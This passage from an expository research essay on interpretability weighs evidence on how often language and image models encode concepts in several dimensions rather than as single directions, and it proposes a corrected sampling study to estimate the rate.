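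The second reason is a weakness of the search, which examines only two dimensions at a time. For each GPT-2 cluster, Engels and colleagues scored up to four planes (principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on) and averaged the scores. Each plane shows only part of a feature with more than two dimensions. For points spread evenly over a sphere in three dimensions, the mutual information between the two coordinates in any plane is 0.79 bits, less than the 0.95 bits of GPT-2's noisy weekday circle. For a sphere in six dimensions, it's 0.05 bits. A feature shaped like this is irreducible, but it would look almost perfectly separable in every plane and so rank low.

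Mistral also has a circular encoding that a simple plot misses. Given the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the model has to represent the answer, Wednesday, at the last token. The two largest principal components there showed no obvious pattern for the answer. Engels and colleagues fitted the part of the activation that depends separately on the starting day and the number of days, then subtracted it. The two largest principal components of the remainder in layer 25 showed a clear circle of answer days. This method required labels for both inputs, so a search without labels would probably have missed the circle.

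The shares of 0.6% and 0.1% are therefore best read as low estimates. The fourth reason could still be true, though, because a search that misses many features would also find few if few existed.

### Concepts chosen because they vary

Bhalla and colleagues started from concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour, instead of from clusters. In plots of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, they found curved shapes on which similar values were close together.

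The sample shows that many multidimensional encodings exist, but it can't give a rate because its concepts were chosen for being continuous, which excluded nouns, names, topics and punctuation marks. The group of latents for uncertainty in scientific measurements is better evidence in this respect because nobody was looking for it. It shows that the list of known cases is incomplete, but one unexpected find is little evidence of how many remain.

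The plots also show less than they seem to. Suppose a model represents temperature with ten on/off features, "above 10 degrees", "above 20 degrees" and so on up to 100, each along its own perpendicular direction. Number the eleven possible states t = 0 to 10, by how many features are on. Up to scale, the first two principal components are

c₁ = cos(π(t + ½)/11)

c₂ = cos(2π(t + ½)/11) = 2c₁² − 1

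so the points lie exactly on a parabola. These two components explain 62% and 16% of the variance, and the plot shows a neat arc. Yet the model has only single-direction features. The mixture index would reveal this, because ten of the eleven states lie in the hyperplane where the last feature is off. More generally, an arc tends to appear whenever neighbouring values have more similar vectors than distant ones, whatever the model does with them.

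How common multidimensional encodings are also depends on how much bending counts. Bhalla and colleagues expected temperature, age, formality and sentence length each to form a line, but the strict definition counts such a line as irreducible even if it bends only slightly. They also write that the word "manifold" is partly convention and "partly hope", and that whether real representations satisfy the mathematical definition remains an open problem.

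Their claim is more convincing when limited to continuous variables. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts curves wherever the co-occurrence of words depends on the distance between their values, which should hold for many quantities and dates. We would then need to know what share of a model's variables are continuous, and we can't work that out from a list of continuous variables.

### Stable rank in an image model

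The claim that *most* concepts are multidimensional comes from a study of DINOv3, an image model. Fel and colleagues trained block-sparse featurizers on its activations and calculated the stable rank of each block's coordinates, which is 1 if the block varies along only one direction. As they allowed larger blocks, the mean stable rank across about 32,000 blocks levelled off near 3, and it stayed between 2 and 4 even with 16 dimensions available.

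This is a much better sample than a list of chosen concepts, because it covers a whole dictionary. Concluding from it that most concepts are multidimensional would take several further steps.

The mean stable rank alone doesn't determine whether most blocks are multidimensional. If no block had a stable rank above 4, a mean of 3 would allow at most a third of them to have a stable rank of 1, while a mean of 2 would allow up to two thirds. Fel and colleagues report that blocks rarely exceed 4, so it is fairly safe to infer from a mean near 3 that most blocks are multidimensional.

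Stable rank can also be lower than the number of dimensions a feature needs. The block for curve orientation in InceptionV1 has three main waves, with 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The waves span six dimensions, but if each wave's variance is split equally between its two directions, the largest single direction has 29.5%, and the stable rank is about 3.4. In a cone like GPT-2's weekdays, intensity varies more than position on the circle. If intensity has three times the variance of each of the circle's two directions, the stable rank is (3 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 1.7, although the cone fills three dimensions. "Two to four" is therefore only a rough guide to embedding dimension.

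The most doubtful step is inferring that a block encodes one irreducible feature because it uses several dimensions. A block containing two independent on/off features of equal variance has a stable rank of 2, the same as a circle. Three equally common features that exclude each other form a triangle, which also has a stable rank of 2. Training encourages such combinations, because a block with spare dimensions can lower the reconstruction error by using them for anything else that varies on the same image patches. A stable rank above 1 would therefore be unsurprising even if every feature in DINOv3 were a single direction.

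Fel and colleagues show one block that covers both cabbages and cauliflowers. It could be one feature, for a family of vegetables with continuous variation, or two features in one block. They generated images for points along paths through the block, and these changed smoothly from leaves to florets. This is only weak evidence for a single feature, since one can also generate an image for a point halfway between two unrelated directions. In another block, one region responds to the bottom of an arch and another to the top. Fel and colleagues describe the points in such blocks as dense, connected clouds, which is evidence against a mixture of separate categories but not against independent features, because two independent quantities also fill a connected cloud. Calculating the separability and mixture indices for each block would be a more direct test.

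The result may also depend on dictionary size. The block size that gave the shortest description of DINOv3's activations shrank as the number of blocks grew. A larger dictionary may divide broad groups into narrower concepts with fewer dimensions each. Fel and colleagues report this trend for description length, so stable rank may or may not follow it.

The same may not be true of language models. Fel and colleagues limit their conclusion to vision models and suggest that the result arises because images are projections of a three-dimensional world. Almost every photograph shows objects whose angle, size and lighting can vary continuously. Text consists of separate tokens, and much of what distinguishes one passage from another, such as its language, topic or the names in it, is categorical. Even for vision, Fel and colleagues "would not call this a final answer", and they doubt that block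 sparsity is the right assumption in every domain.

For language models, the closest figure comes from GPT-2, where 14 dimensions hold 90% of the variance of temporal concepts. Dalili and Mahdavi take this as confirmation that the concepts occupy a low-dimensional subspace. But if each of the 23 names of days, months and seasons had one fixed vector, they could span at most 22 dimensions after centring, even if arranged arbitrarily. Including years would raise that limit. The 14 dimensions also cover several variables together, so they are not comparable with the three dimensions of an average DINOv3 block.

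The block ranks in Dalili and Mahdavi's own dictionary would also need careful interpretation, because their training penalty removes any direction in which a block's activations vary too little. A stronger penalty therefore gives lower ranks for the same model. Half of the artificial shapes in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* are straight lines, so they are suitable for testing how often a method mistakes a line for a higher-dimensional shape, but they can't be used to estimate how common multidimensional encodings are in language models.

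### The case for single directions

Treating concepts as single directions has worked well in practice. Besides directions for places and dates, Engels and colleagues list directions for the truth of a statement and the state of an Othello board. Fel and colleagues call the assumption that concepts are straight lines "surprisingly powerful", though they want to replace it.

There is also reason to expect single directions to outnumber multidimensional encodings. Many of the things a text can mention, such as a particular landmark, a programming language or a quotation mark, are either present or absent, so one direction is enough for each. Fel and colleagues also note that if the active features are to keep separate subspaces, their dimensions can't add up to more than the model has, so features with more dimensions leave room for fewer at a time. Michaud and colleagues' finding that few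 decoder directions in Gemma Scope are nearly parallel is consistent with this view, although it rules out only fine tiling.

Success with single directions is weaker evidence of one-dimensional encoding than it looks, for much the same reasons that a high stable rank is weaker evidence than it looks. If a variable has only two values, such as true and false, the difference between their average vectors is always a single direction, whatever the rest of the encoding looks like. A direction that predicts a quantity well may also capture only part of a curved encoding, as with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

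The same encoding of numbers can be evidence for either one-dimensional or multidimensional features, because researchers could count it as ten one-dimensional features, one for each last digit, or as one circle. Gould and colleagues found single directions that respond to numbers with the same last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers lie on a circle with period 10. A probe for one last digit would succeed on that circle, because each digit has its own position and a straight line can separate it from the other nine.

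In Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory of atomic features, from October 2026, all features have one dimension by definition, so the share of multidimensional features would be zero. A researcher would still need both dimensions of the weekday circle to move a representation from Monday to Thursday. The theory redefines "feature" but doesn't determine how many variables need several directions at once.

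Most features in language models are probably one-dimensional if each counts once, because texts contain so many categories. This is a judgement that nobody has confirmed by measurement. Multidimensional features can still be important, since a few that are active on every token can account for much of the variance.

### A study that would give a rate

Estimating how common multidimensional features are in language models would require a random sample of features and a known error rate for the test used to identify them. The meaning of the estimate depends on the sampling method. Drawing units from the dictionary's full list gives the share of features that are multidimensional. Drawing a random token and then one of the units active on it gives more weight to common features, and choosing among those units in proportion to their squared length gives a share of the variance. The units should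 be blocks or regrouped latents, because otherwise a variable spread over 12 latents would have 12 chances of being selected.

The study could then proceed as follows.

1. Train block dictionaries of several sizes on a language model, with several random seeds, and draw a few hundred units.
2. For each unit, measure the separability and mixture indices on text that wasn't used for training, in the full subspace and not only in planes. Flag the units that look irreducible.
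3. Build artificial activations from single-direction features alone, with realistic frequencies and correlations, and run the same procedure on them. The share flagged is the false-alarm rate.
4. Add circles, helices and spheres to the artificial data. The share of these that the procedure flags is the detection rate.
5. For each unit flagged in the language model, swap its best single direction between prompts, then its whole subspace, and compare the effects on the output.

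The first four steps give a corrected estimate:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the procedure flags 12% of 400 units, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 60%, the corrected estimate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or about 13%, with a margin of roughly six percentage points from sampling alone. Without the correction, one couldn't tell whether 12% was too high or too low. The two rates apply only if the artificial data resembles real activations. That is the hardest condition to meet, because the frequencies and correlations of a language model's true features are unknown.

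The fifth step tests whether the model's behaviour depends on more than one dimension of the variable. If swapping one direction has nearly the full effect, the other dimensions don't matter for those prompts, even if the points clearly form a curve. If only swapping the whole subspace has that effect, the model needs more than one dimension, whether we call the variable one feature or several.
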